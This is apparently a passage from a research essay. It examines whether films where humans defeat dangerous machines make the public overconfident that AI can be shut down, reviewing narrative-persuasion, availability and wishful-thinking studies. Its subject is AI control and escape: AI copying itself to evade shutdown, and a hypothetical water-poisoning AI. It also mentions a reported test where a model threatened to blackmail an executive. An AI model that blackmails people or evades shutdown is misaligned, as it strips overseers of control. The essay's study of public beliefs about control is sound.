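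People who had read a story containing a false claim were less inclined to believe the truth than people who had read the unrelated story. The difference was 0.34 points on a nine-point scale immediately after reading and 0.61 points two weeks later. True claims had no significant effect at either time. Psychologists call this kind of growth in a false claim's influence a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people forget where they heard a claim sooner than they forget the claim itself, so they stop discounting it as fiction. Marsh and colleagues' finding that readers lose track of the source within a week fits this explanation.

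The evidence for growth is weak. In Appel and Richter's study, the widening gap between true and false claims was statistically significant. But the change for false claims alone, from 0.34 to 0.61, was only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. Each of the two groups had 29 people, and the study has no known direct replication.

Films may also be poorly suited to producing a sleeper effect. In a meta-analysis of sleeper effects in persuasion generally, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) found that persuasion grew more over time when people received the reason to doubt a message after the message itself. Cinema audiences, however, know that a film is fiction before it begins.

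Another problem is that participants may guess a study's purpose and answer to match. *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will* is a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers collect their data. People who read a short text denying free will believed in free will less on the same day, the next day and a week later. In the final experiment, the researchers kept participants from connecting the later questions with the earlier reading, and the delayed effect disappeared. The text was an argument, not a story, but Appel and Richter's participants also returned for a second session of the same experiment, and some may have remembered the story and answered to match.

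Oschatz and Marker's pooled results suggest that the advantage of stories over other messages lasts but does not grow. The overall advantage was 0.14 immediately and 0.16 at follow-ups from one day to six months later. Because these figures only compare the two kinds of message, the effects of both could have faded at the same rate. None of these studies followed people for anything close to the decades that have passed since many viewers saw the films they remember.

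### What carries over to beliefs about AI

According to Green and Appel, Gerrig and Prentice found that people mostly take from stories the claims that would apply anywhere, not details tied to the story's own world. Viewers of a political drama may change their minds about a policy, but they don't come to believe that the actor is president. Similarly, we shouldn't expect viewers of *The Terminator* to believe in Skynet, but the ideas that a dangerous machine always has a weak point and that somebody will find it in time are general enough for viewers to adopt.

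People also generalize from a single case when they know it is not typical. In a 1999 experiment by Jeffrey Strange and Cynthia Leung, which Green and Appel describe, some readers learned beforehand that a story about a student leaving high school was not a typical case. The story still influenced their views on why students drop out. Similarly, a viewer who knows that HAL is one fictional computer could come away with a slightly different view of computers in general.

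Other features of the experiments are less applicable to AI films. The characters in "The Kidnapping" state their false facts outright, whereas viewers of a film about AI usually have to infer what it implies about real machines, and may reach different conclusions. The meta-analyses count any movement towards the story's message as persuasion, so they cannot show whether a film in which a machine attacks and loses would affect perceived threat or perceived efficacy more. Finding out would require experiments that vary the ending or measure the two beliefs separately.

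Efficacy in this literature also tends to mean people's confidence in their own abilities. Green and Appel report that a character who struggles and then succeeds can raise viewers' confidence that they could do the same, for example by giving up an unhealthy habit. But most viewers will probably never have to shut down a rogue AI themselves, so their beliefs about off switches are about what engineers and governments would manage to do on their behalf.

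Most people know that brushing their teeth is good for them, yet false stories still shifted such beliefs in experiments. Few people know anything about shutting down an AI that runs on thousands of computers, so they have less knowledge to contradict a film about it, and the effect might be larger. Knowledge doesn't always protect people, either. In Green's *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (2004), 152 students read about a gay man at a college fraternity reunion, and those with relevant knowledge or experience became more absorbed. However, Green and Appel cite a study in which readers engaged less with stories set in the past that contained modern technology. An engineer who notices a computer's absurd design may similarly become less absorbed and start objecting.

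The largest difference is the amount of exposure. Experiments typically test one story once, while a filmgoer may see dozens of machines defeated over a lifetime, along with a few that win. The total effect could be far greater than seven points if each human victory added to the effect of the last, or about the same if later ones only repeated the first. A film like *Colossus* might also undo some of it. A survey comparing people who watch many such films with people who watch few would not show whether the effect accumulates, because viewers choose what to watch. In *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias*, Wimmer, Richter and colleagues (2026) asked people to pick a text about migration. In one of their two experiments, the preference for texts that matched existing views was stronger for stories than for expository texts. People who already believe that humans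 would win may likewise prefer films in which they do.

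## Why might a vivid or hoped-for victory seem more likely?

Viewers may remember how a film ended even if they take no particular claim from it. Two habits of judgment could turn that memory into confidence that humans would beat a real machine. The first is the availability heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The second is a tendency to expect what one hopes for. Psychologists have good evidence for the first and mixed evidence for the second. No known experiment has tested whether either habit affects judgments about people's ability to stop a dangerous AI.

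### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named the availability heuristic in *Availability*. It usually works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it goes wrong when something besides frequency makes a thing memorable.

In one of their ten studies, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, such as William Fulbright. Others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. One set of listeners wrote down every name they could remember. On average they managed 12.3 of the famous names but only 8.4 of the others. Another 99 listeners judged whether they had heard more men or more women, and 80 of them chose the sex with the famous names, even though it always had fewer names on the list.

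The groups differed by a single name, so this result shows only that availability can sway a close judgment. A study of letters found a larger error. A typical English text has twice as many words with K in third place as words that begin with K, but words are easier to find by their first letter. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether K and four other letters, all more common in third place, appear more often first or third. Of the 152, 105 thought first place more common for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that each letter appears first twice as often as third. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the error.

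Those questions had answers that anyone could check, but nobody can look up how often humans defeat a machine more capable than themselves. Tversky and Kahneman speculated that when an event seems unique, people make up a story that leads to it, then judge how likely the event is by how easily the story comes to mind and how plausible it sounds. They expected people to consider only the simplest stories, and thought that one compelling story could keep others from coming to mind, especially those with a different outcome. A film provides such a story, so someone who has watched Dave Bowman pull out HAL's memory doesn't have to invent a way to stop a computer.

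But their own example of a film's influence involves fear. They supposed that many readers had left a film about an accidental nuclear war thinking such a war more likely. They gave no data for this, and presented it as a common experience, like the temporary rise in worry that drivers feel after passing an overturned car. Availability could therefore raise perceived threat as well as perceived efficacy. A person who has just pictured Skynet's missiles might give a gloomier answer than one who has just pictured the hydraulic press.

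It is also unclear whether ease of recall matters more than the number of examples recalled. People asked to list twelve occasions when they behaved assertively rate themselves as less assertive than people asked to list six, apparently because the last few are hard to remember. Other evidence suggests that the number of examples matters more. One unforgettable human victory could outweigh a dozen half-remembered ones if ease matters more, but probably not if number does.

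### Picturing victory and defeat

Just imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. Having some students also explain the imagined result made no further difference, which suggests that the image mattered more than any reasons they found for it.

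In Carroll's second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious match at the end of the season. The two groups' predictions of the team's overall record did not differ. Perhaps imagining a season had less effect on those predictions because students could estimate the record from past seasons. If so, films might affect people's answers to "would humans win?" more than their answers to a narrower question, such as how long an operator would need to disconnect a data centre.

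Trying to imagine an outcome can also make it seem less likely, if the outcome is hard to picture. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, reprinted from 1985) began from results like Carroll's. In one earlier study, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them, and homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe later. But Sherman and colleagues found that people who struggled to imagine having a disease came to think themselves less likely to catch it.

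Together, these findings provide a plausible mechanism for the claim about underdog victories. A film makes rescue easy to picture, but defeat by a superior planner is hard to picture in detail, because anyone who could foresee the machine's moves could also try to block them. A weak chess player can be nearly certain of losing to a grandmaster without knowing how it will happen. Someone who tries and fails to imagine how an AI would win may mistake that difficulty for a sign that the AI would lose.

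Tversky and Kahneman proposed a related error, the "fallacy of initiative", but did not test it. A player commits it when she assumes her opponent has less initiative and imagination than she does. They thought it might explain why a mediocre chess player discovers so many new possibilities when she switches sides. A person makes the same error if she imagines cutting a machine's power but doesn't consider that it may have copied itself elsewhere first.

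However, people may find it easy to imagine a working off switch for reasons other than films. Most people have turned off a computer thousands of times, and it has nearly always stopped. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study of flood plains, whose managers seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the upper limit of what they had to prepare for. Ordinary experience with computers could similarly make people confident in off switches even if they had never seen *2001*. Availability would still explain their confidence, but the claim that it came from stories would be wrong.

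How easily people can imagine something can affect serious judgments too. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about a murder in which the defendant's DNA matched the evidence. They gave more weight to his claim that the match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. Similarly, people who can recall several films in which somebody finds a machine's weak point might give more weight to a small chance of that happening.

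### When a danger feels close

If imagination affects judgment, a scenario about the viewer's own life might have more influence than one about a stranger. Sinclair, Stanley and colleagues (2021) reported in *Imagining a Personalized Scenario Selectively Increases Perceived Risk of Viral Transmission for Older Adults* that imagining such a scenario during the COVID-19 pandemic raised older adults' sense of the risk. In *Risks real and imagined*, Bulley and Schacter (2021) give the example of a dinner for close friends and family where one guest starts coughing. The guest tests positive three days later and turns out to have infected the host.

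*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised stories on two policy issues. One group wrote about living through an imagined event, and a language model suggested how to continue whenever they paused. In the first experiment, with 1,007 adults, the event was a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist after cuts to training grants. A second group read a ready-made story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. A third used the same program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 adults, had the same structure, but the event was a cyberattack on satellites.

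The personalised stories made the danger feel closer to participants' own lives than the ready-made stories did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Attitudes to policy changed less consistently. Support rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding. Compared with unrelated writing, the rises were 0.67 for satellite security and 0.10 for science funding, and the smaller rise could easily be chance.

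Part of that gap may come from measurement, because Ashkinaze and colleagues replaced two attitude questions with seven more sensitive ones for the second experiment. Knowledge also mattered in the first experiment, where attitudes changed noticeably among people unfamiliar with science funding and hardly at all among the rest. Most people know little about shutting down an AI, so their views might be easier to change. But feeling close to a danger is different from thinking it likely, and neither experiment asked whether anyone could stop the event. If a woman reads a story in which an AI cuts off her own water supply, the threat could feel real to her without changing her view of whether people could shut the AI down.

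### Treating films as a sample

In older research on the effects of years of viewing, the American communication scholar George Gerbner compared the world shown on television with viewers' beliefs about the real one. Heavy viewers tended to give answers closer to the television version, for example by overestimating their chance of encountering violence. Gerbner called this gradual influence cultivation. The differences between heavy and light viewers' answers were generally small, and the two groups also differ in age, education and where they live, so it has been hard to establish that television caused the differences in their answers.

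The consumer psychologist L. J. Shrum explained cultivation as a by-product of how memory works. People estimating how common a crime is recall a few examples and rarely consider where each came from. Heavy viewers remember more examples from television and refresh those memories more often. Shrum and colleagues found that heavy viewers also answered such questions faster, which fits the idea that their examples were easier to recall. If the explanation is right, reminding people of the source before they answer (source priming) should weaken the effect.

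The explanation applies imperfectly to AI. People estimating how common crime is can also draw on the news and their neighbours' experience, but nobody has real examples of humanity fighting a more capable machine, so films may supply most of what comes to mind. However, viewers are unlikely to mistake Skynet's defeat for a real event, though they can easily forget whether they saw a burglary in a drama or on the news.

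A small calculation shows how much depends on how far she discounts fiction. Statisticians often describe a belief about an unknown proportion with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). The two numbers work like a tally of wins and losses, and the average estimate is a / (a + b). Suppose a woman starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats every possible rate of human victory as equally likely and averages 50%. She then remembers ten films about dangerous machines, eight of which humans win, roughly the share in Boyd's count. If each film counts as a fraction w of a real case, her new estimate is:

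(1 + 8w) / (2 + 10w)

If she treats the films as real cases, w is 1 and her estimate rises to 9/12, or 75%. If she gives each film a tenth of the weight of a real case, it rises to 1.8/3, or 60%. If she ignores the films, it stays at 50%. The table also includes a filmgoer who remembers fifty such films with the same share of victories.

| Weight of each film | 10 films, 8 human wins | 50 films, 40 human wins |
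|---|---|---|
| Same as a real case | 75% | 79% |
| One tenth of a real case | 60% | 71% |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |

The keen filmgoer ends up at 71% even though she discounts every film by nine tenths. This figure assumes each film adds something new instead of repeating a familiar plot. The right weight is close to zero, because film endings provide almost no evidence about real machines. Nobody has measured the weight people use.

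The effect also depends on the prior. A woman who starts at 50% but with a firmer prior, Beta(10, 10), would reach only 60% after counting all ten films as real cases, and 51% if she counted each as a tenth of a case. Because the films pull estimates towards 80%, they could also make a very confident person slightly less confident. An engineer who starts at 90%, with Beta(9, 1), would fall to 85% if she counted the ten films as real.

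### Wanting the humans to win

Audiences hope for these victories while they watch as well as remembering them afterward, and research on underdogs helps to explain why. Vandello, Goldschmied and Richards (2007), in *The Appeal of the Underdog*, found that people supported an Olympic competitor more when the researchers presented it as the underdog. In a second study, on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, everyone read the same essay on the region's history but saw different maps, one of which made the Palestinian side look smaller than Israel, according to Phys.org's *The appeal of the underdog* (2007). Participants supported either side more when it appeared to be the underdog.

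Two further studies examined why people support underdogs. People thought an underdog team tried harder, and this impression statistically explained much of their liking for it. But they did not side with a likely loser that had more resources than its opponent. In one version described in Undark's *Why We Root for the Underdog* (2016), about two thirds backed the favourite once they learned that its payroll was $35 million and its opponent's was $100 million. The human heroes of AI films usually have the poor odds, few resources and visible effort that attract support, whereas computers show no signs of exertion.

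In *Rooting for (and then Abandoning) the Underdog*, Kim, Allison and colleagues (2008) demonstrated both this sympathy for underdogs and conditions that limit it. Hindle (2006), one of Kim's co-authors, had studied such conditions in business for her master's thesis, *Conditional love*. She found people less willing to support an underdog when the outcome had serious consequences, though her two studies were small, with 48 and 45 participants.

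Even if people abandon underdogs when the stakes are high, they would still want humanity to win a conflict with AI, however high the stakes. Hindle's participants could choose the stronger company, but people threatened by a machine can't change sides. They would want humanity to win even if it were the favourite, so the underdog effect isn't needed to explain why they hope for a human victory in real life, though it may explain why they enjoy these films.

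Supporting an underdog is different from expecting it to succeed. In a dissertation also titled *The Appeal of the Underdog*, Goldschmied (2007) argued that people associate the word itself with future success, even though dictionaries define an underdog as one expected to lose. His participants made this association and expected underdogs to do better than their initial odds implied. Goldschmied and Vandello (2009), in *The Advantage of Disadvantage*, found that people saw political underdogs as warmer than frontrunners and no less competent. But people can raise their estimate of a team's chances, say from 10% to 25%, and the team will still be likely to lose.

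### Does hope raise expectations?

Desirability bias is psychologists' term for thinking an outcome more likely because one wants it. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out that supporters' optimism about their candidate doesn't show that hope caused it. In the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. But knowing a candidate's strengths could make a voter both like him and expect him to win, and some voters switch to whoever seems to be ahead. A proper test has to change what people want and then see whether their expectations change too.

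Krizan and Windschitl pooled experiments that varied whether people wanted an outcome. Most used games of chance in which researchers told people that drawing a certain card would win or lose them money. When people had to say whether the card would come up, the odds of predicting it were 2.26 times as high when they wanted it. For instance, if 40% of players predicted a card that would cost them money, about 60% would predict the same card when it paid.

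When people instead stated how likely the card was, the effect disappeared, with a pooled difference of 0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval –0.10 to 0.12). For real-world events such as competitions and stock market movements, the pooled effect on stated likelihood was small, at 0.20. That estimate came from only five samples with 409 people in total, and the results varied a lot.

In a later review, *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (2009), Krizan and Windschitl suggested that the pattern comes largely from biased guessing. People with no reason to choose one answer over another tend to guess the one they would like to be true. Krizan, Windschitl and their colleagues found support for this using trivia questions, paying people more if certain answers turned out to be correct. The payments had almost no effect on predictions unless the question was so hard that both answers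 seemed equally plausible.

Many people might have no idea whether humans could defeat a superhuman AI. If a pollster asks such a person "would humans win, yes or no?", she may say yes because she hopes so. Asked for a probability, she might say 50%. A yes-or-no poll could therefore make the public look more confident of victory than it is.

Research on football fans offers evidence that hope can influence more than guesses. For *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) collected predictions from American football fans in every week of the 2008 season. The fans stayed too optimistic about the teams they liked, even though they had incentives to be accurate and saw the results of earlier games. Their optimism was as strong after four months as after four weeks, and the researchers used differences in the fans' preferences and in the match-ups to trace it to desire. In a separate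 experiment, Simmons and Massey offered some fans $50 for correctly predicting the winner of a single game, and fans still favoured their own team.

These fans got regular feedback and remained biased, so people forecasting a conflict with AI, who get none, might be biased too. But fans choose their teams, follow them for years and enjoy being loyal, and it isn't clear that people feel the same way about humanity's chances. Hope can also lower expectations. Krizan and Windschitl describe people who expect less to prepare for disappointment, and others who avoid sounding optimistic for fear of tempting fate.

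Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people dwell on outcomes they badly want, such as winning a sweepstake, or dread, such as a plane crash, and that this makes those outcomes seem more likely. A person who often thinks about AI could therefore overestimate the chance of extinction as readily as the chance of rescue.

Finally, nearly all this research concerns outcomes that the person judging cannot influence. A runner who badly wants to win a race will train harder, so her desire gives her some reason to expect success. If an AI got out of control, most people could only watch, but some engineers would be trying to stop it. Their determination could reasonably make them more confident, though much less so if the system could copy itself faster than they could shut it down.

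## Which experiments come closest to testing the claim?

There is no known experiment in which participants were shown a story about humans defeating a dangerous AI and then judged how likely a real off switch would be to work. Some researchers have tested whether a fictional victory raises perceived efficacy, but on subjects such as climate policy. Others have studied fiction about robots and AI, but mostly asked whether people like the technology, fear it or want governments to restrict it.

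### A fictional victory on another subject

The largest relevant experiment is about politics. In *The narrative of policy change*, Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023) tested whether a five-minute cartoon could make Americans more confident that their government responds to citizens. In the cartoon, a young woman named Annie loses her dog in a heatwave. She has given up on the government until an elderly man persuades her to help with a climate march. Thousands turn up, a news programme broadcasts her interview nationwide, and the march becomes part of a movement that forces the government to pass a climate bill. The plot resembles an underdog-victory story, with an unresponsive government in place of the machine.

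The 5,879 participants all believed that humans cause climate change, and none knew that the government had made substantial progress on it in 2022. About a third, the control group, watched videos about emissions targets. The rest learned about the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in US history, which had passed a few months earlier. Half of them then also watched the cartoon.

Participants rated their agreement with three statements about citizens' influence on climate policy. News of the real law raised their combined score by 0.07 standard deviations, and the cartoon raised it by a further 0.51. The invented success therefore raised people's confidence far more than the real one. The comparison slightly favors the cartoon, though, because it showed citizens bringing about a law, which is what the questions were about, while viewers of the video on the real law learned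 only that it followed years of advocacy.

Page and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the chance that Congress would pass a climate bill if 2% of Americans contacted their representatives, and again if 10% did. The gap between the two estimates shows how much difference participants thought the extra pressure would make. The cartoon widened this gap by only 0.9 percentage points, about a tenth of the control group's average gap. The claim about off switches concerns probabilities, so this small result may be a better guide than the large one. A viewer could agree much more strongly that humans would find a way to stop an AI and still give nearly the same estimate of the odds.

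One to four days later, 85% of the participants answered another survey, advertised from a different researcher's account as being about political activity in general. Nobody reported connecting it with the first. The cartoon still raised a similar index of efficacy, but by 0.2 standard deviations instead of 0.51. Some of the effect may have faded, and some participants may have answered the first survey in ways they thought would please the researchers. The questions had also changed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

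The cartoon made viewers slightly more worried about climate change, by 0.09 standard deviations, rather than complacent. They also felt more motivated and less anxious, but sadder and angrier. They gave 19% more to climate lobbying groups and were 54% more likely to click on a map of upcoming marches, though no more likely to start a letter to Congress. News of the real law had the opposite effect on one measure, slightly reducing people's desire for further government action. So the story raised both perceived threat and perceived efficacy, and people did more as a result. But these viewers could join a march themselves, whereas most viewers of *The Terminator* would have to rely on engineers to shut down a dangerous AI.

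The experiment had no version of the cartoon in which the march failed, so it cannot show that Annie's victory caused the change, rather than the music, the pictures or the elderly man's speech about democracy.

### When only the ending changes

Climate researchers have isolated the effect of an ending, using factual appeals instead of fiction. They showed 449 Americans one of two versions of a climate change video, which differed only in the last six seconds and the closing text that followed, which was either hopeful or gloomy. On a scale from 0 to 7, people rated the risk from global warming at 5.17 after the hopeful ending and 5.56 after the gloomy one. This lower sense of threat after a hopeful ending is one form the complacency worry could take.

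A further experiment in the same series, with 1,115 people, added a fatalistic ending which suggested that it was too late. The researchers asked participants whether they believed that their own actions influenced climate change. Average answers did not differ detectably between the three endings. With at least 365 people per ending, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, so the result is modest evidence against the idea that a hopeful ending raises efficacy by itself. However, the experiment used a single question with four possible answers, and people who think their own actions make no difference may still have great faith in engineers.

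In three experiments on cautionary tales, stories that warn the audience about a danger, a happy ending led people to reflect more on the warning and then to believe it more. If the same applies to films about AI, a human victory could make audiences take the danger more seriously, which is nearly the opposite of the climate video's effect. Perhaps people find a warning easier to think about when the story ends well, while an appeal with no plot does no more than improve their mood. Nobody has tested which pattern AI films follow.

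Bleak fiction doesn't necessarily make people feel helpless either. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Jones and Paris report three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violent action. They found no evidence that the stories lowered political trust or efficacy. Audiences might likewise learn from *The Matrix* that people ought to resist the machines, but not whether resistance would work. That would change their values, whereas the claim about underdog victories concerns how likely they think humans are to win.

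### What viewers of robot films think of robots

Most studies of AI fiction compare people who watch a lot of it with people who watch little. Their results conflict, and these studies are all limited because viewers choose their own films.

In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (2011), Riek, Adams and Robinson asked 287 people which of twelve robot films they had seen and used a questionnaire to measure their negative attitudes to robots. People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes, with a correlation of –.28, which accounts for about 8% of the differences between people. Three films with likeable robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, were each linked to warmer attitudes, while films with hostile robots, including *The Terminator* and *2001*, had no detectable link. But nearly half of the participants were attending an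 immersive screening of *Blade Runner* in London, and Riek and colleagues acknowledged that people who enjoy such films are probably already interested in technology.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found the reverse among keen fans. They surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which campaigners for a ban call "killer robots", and described the survey in an article for Good Authority, a political science website. They varied whether the questions used that label, and whether participants gave their views on the weapons before or after reporting which science fiction films they had seen. Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

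People who had seen a great many of the films were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if the film questions came first. The link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation. The effect of question order is more interesting because the experiment varied the order independently of people's taste in films. It suggests that bringing films to mind can affect judgment in people who have plenty of them to remember, as the availability heuristic would predict. But the effect holds for a small group of enthusiasts, and it doesn't show that they doubted a weapon could be controlled, since a person could object to letting a robot decide whom to kill while being sure that soldiers can always switch it off.

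When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views in their own words, most gave moral or tactical reasons and few mentioned science fiction. This is weak evidence that films had little influence on those views, since people often don't know where their opinions come from.

Following the same people over time gives slightly better evidence about causes. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) used a national panel surveyed more than once in 2020. People who followed technology news became more supportive of AI. Science fiction viewing was related to changes in support only when combined with other habits, such as following the news or talking about technology. If films affect attitudes to AI, they may do so mainly by giving people images to associate with what they hear elsewhere.

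An earlier experiment by Bingaman and others, which Brewer and colleagues describe, supports this interpretation. Participants saw pictures of either menacing AI characters, such as Skynet and the Marvel villain Ultron, or harmless helper robots. They also read about AI either as a source of social progress or as a danger that might get out of control. Support for AI was lowest among those who saw the menacing pictures and read the warning, and highest among those who saw the helpers and read about progress. The pictures alone did not determine support for AI, which again combines how dangerous and how useful people think it is.

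A later survey came closer to measuring how people judge odds. In February 2024, 1,015 American adults said how likely people were to develop technologies for uploading a human mind to a computer and for making other planets habitable. Those who felt more immersed in the science fiction they watched thought both more likely. They may simply have more faith in human engineering, which could lead them to expect that people could stop a rogue machine or, equally, that people could build one nobody can stop.

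### Showing people a whole film

Unlike the surveys, one experiment assigned people to watch a particular film. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 29 people *Robot and Frank* (2012), about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and his service robot. Another 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, released the same summer, about journalists investigating a man who says he is building a time machine. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea afterwards of what a humanoid robot is. People with a clearer idea felt more connection between such robots and themselves, and those who felt more connection were more willing to buy or use one. The pattern held two weeks later.

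The experiment shows that researchers can test a full-length film and measure its effects after a delay. It provides little evidence about fear and none about control, because the robot is a friend and nobody has to defeat it. The experiment was also small. With 28 people in each group, a study needs a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is more than twice the average effect of a story on beliefs. Random assignment tested only the first link in the chain, from the film to the clearer idea. The later links are correlations between people's answers.

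Appel and colleagues also describe two findings relevant to science fiction in general. People who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a factual leaflet about it. David Rapp and colleagues found that readers used information from fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used information from stories with ordinary settings. Most experiments on narrative persuasion use ordinary settings, such as a shopping centre or a university. If a setting full of robots leads viewers to keep the story separate from reality, those experiments may overestimate the effects of AI films.

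### Warnings and imagined disasters

The only experiment that has asked people about turning off an AI used newspaper-style articles instead of fiction. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, and found that it makes little or no difference. They also gave 97 people a "doomsday" packet to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views. The packet contained an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a profile of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as he left Google, and a report by the company Anthropic on tests in which its model threatened to blackmail an executive.

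The packet reduced confidence in AI safety testing from 2.17 to 1.85 on a five-point scale. In the four groups that read neutral articles about AI, confidence rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points. Belief in a protective measure can therefore change within an hour. But safety testing happens before anything goes wrong, so people could lose confidence in it and trust the off switch even more.

Hou and colleagues also asked about losing control, including whether, once AI systems are advanced enough, "humans may no longer be able to turn them off". Their analysis of these questions was inconclusive, partly because participants answered three statements before reading and three different, more extreme ones afterwards. Agreement fell by 0.14 points among the doomsday readers and by 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other groups. Since everyone got the same statements, the smaller fall suggests that the doomsday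 articles made people more worried about losing control. Hou and colleagues did not test that comparison, but they have published the individual answers, so another researcher could compare the groups on the statement about turning AI off.

Interviews give some idea of how people use films when they think about AI. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 non-technical students in Budapest. They first asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student really expected. The bad futures were vivid and often came from films, while the good ones were vague, such as better healthcare or more security. Many students thought first of *The Terminator*, and about a third used a film title as shorthand for the future they had in mind. The students rarely treated the films as forecasts, but they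 thought milder versions of the same problems could be real.

This fits the idea that people draw their examples from films, but the examples here were of disaster. One student described everything in flames and a war of humans against robots, with the survivors perhaps living in smaller civilizations. A student who remembers the war in *The Terminator*, but not the hydraulic press that crushes the machine at the end, has learned fear from a story in which the underdog wins. Vicsek and Pinter invited such answers by asking students to imagine a bad future. They did not ask whether the humans in the story would win, so it is unclear whether the students also remembered the victory.

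### Does fiction make people too afraid?

The opposite claim, that stories make people too wary of AI, has a more developed literature and has entered legal debate. One argument aimed at lawmakers is that decades of films about computers and robots that kill people have taught audiences to see AI in a negative light, so lawmakers should correct for this distortion before they pause AI development or require companies to get a licence. If the argument is right, the correction matters because a moratorium may be hard to lift once people are used to it, and licensing may hold back useful inventions.

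The best evidence for the claim comes from Young and Carpenter's study, in which enthusiasts were more hostile to autonomous weapons when they had just been thinking about films, and from the experiment with pictures of Skynet and Ultron. But enthusiasts are a small minority, and the pictures worked in combination with a written warning. In Vicsek and Pinter's interviews, students found disasters much easier to picture than good outcomes, but they mostly distinguished what they could picture from what they expected.

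Several results count against the claim. Riek and colleagues found warmer attitudes among people who had seen more robot films. Young and Carpenter found that neither the frightening label nor the reminder of films affected the general public, and Brewer and colleagues found no simple link between watching science fiction and turning against AI. The only experiment with a complete film used one featuring a likeable robot, so it doesn't show whether a hostile one would frighten people. On this evidence, fiction probably makes some people more wary of AI in some circumstances, but there is little sign that it has frightened the general public.

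Even a clear rise in fear would not show that people are *too* afraid. Hou and colleagues' doomsday readers became warier after reading a risk researcher's overview and the results of real tests. Whether that made their beliefs more or less accurate depends on how dangerous AI is, which no attitude survey can measure. The claim about false confidence has the same problem. A lawmaker who wants to correct for the influence of films would have to discount both the fear that people may have learned from Skynet and any confidence they learned from its defeat, because discounting only the fear would leave any bias toward confidence in place.

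Nobody seems to have run the crucial test of either claim, which would be to randomly assign people to watch a hostile machine win or lose, then ask them how likely a real disaster is and how likely people would be to stop it.

### The missing experiment

Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write a short film with two endings, in which an AI that manages a city's water supply begins to poison it and an engineer fights her way into the data centre to cut the power. In one version, the AI stops and the city recovers. In the other, the AI has already copied itself elsewhere and keeps poisoning the water. Because the films are identical up to the power cut, any difference in what the two audiences believe would come from the ending.

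A third group would see no story and spend the same time on something unrelated. Page and colleagues used timed quiz questions for this. If people who saw the victory gave a power cut a 55% chance of working and people who saw the defeat gave it 45%, researchers couldn't tell without the third group whether the victory had raised confidence or the defeat had lowered it. If the third group also said 45%, the victory had raised confidence.

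Results from an experiment that uses only one film might depend on something particular to that film, such as an unusually convincing lead actor. *Death Narratives, Negative Emotion, and Counterarguing* (2021) reports a health experiment with 735 participants that suggests a way to reduce this problem. The main character either died or survived, and the researchers told the story with four different characters. An AI version could use several heroes and several kinds of machine.

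The questions matter as much as the films. Participants should give a probability from 0 to 100 that each named countermeasure would work, such as shutting down the model, disconnecting the data centre from the network or cutting its electricity, both for an AI on known hardware and for one that can copy itself. A separate question should ask how likely an AI is to turn against people at all, so that a change in perceived threat isn't mistaken for a change in how well people think the countermeasures would work. The study could also include a vaguer statement, such as "humans would find a way", to test whether agreement again changes much more than the probability estimates.

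Asking about several countermeasures would also show whether viewers had learned a specific tactic or become more optimistic in general. A story in which people win by cutting the power would raise estimates only for that countermeasure in the first case, but for all of them in the second. General optimism is plausible, since Page and colleagues' cartoon about a march also made people think better of contacting politicians, which it never showed.

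The researchers would then ask again several weeks later, in a survey that seems unrelated to the first. Some participants should answer only the later survey, because people who have already given a number may repeat it.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) discusses a problem with experiments about technologies that don't yet exist. People may be bad at predicting how they would think and act in an unfamiliar future, and researchers can't check their answers against a real situation. This matters less for the basic experiment, because the claim is about what people believe now. It would matter if researchers wanted to know whether a confident official would wait too long before acting. Participants would then have to run a simulated data centre and decide when to shut it down.

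The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is roughly:

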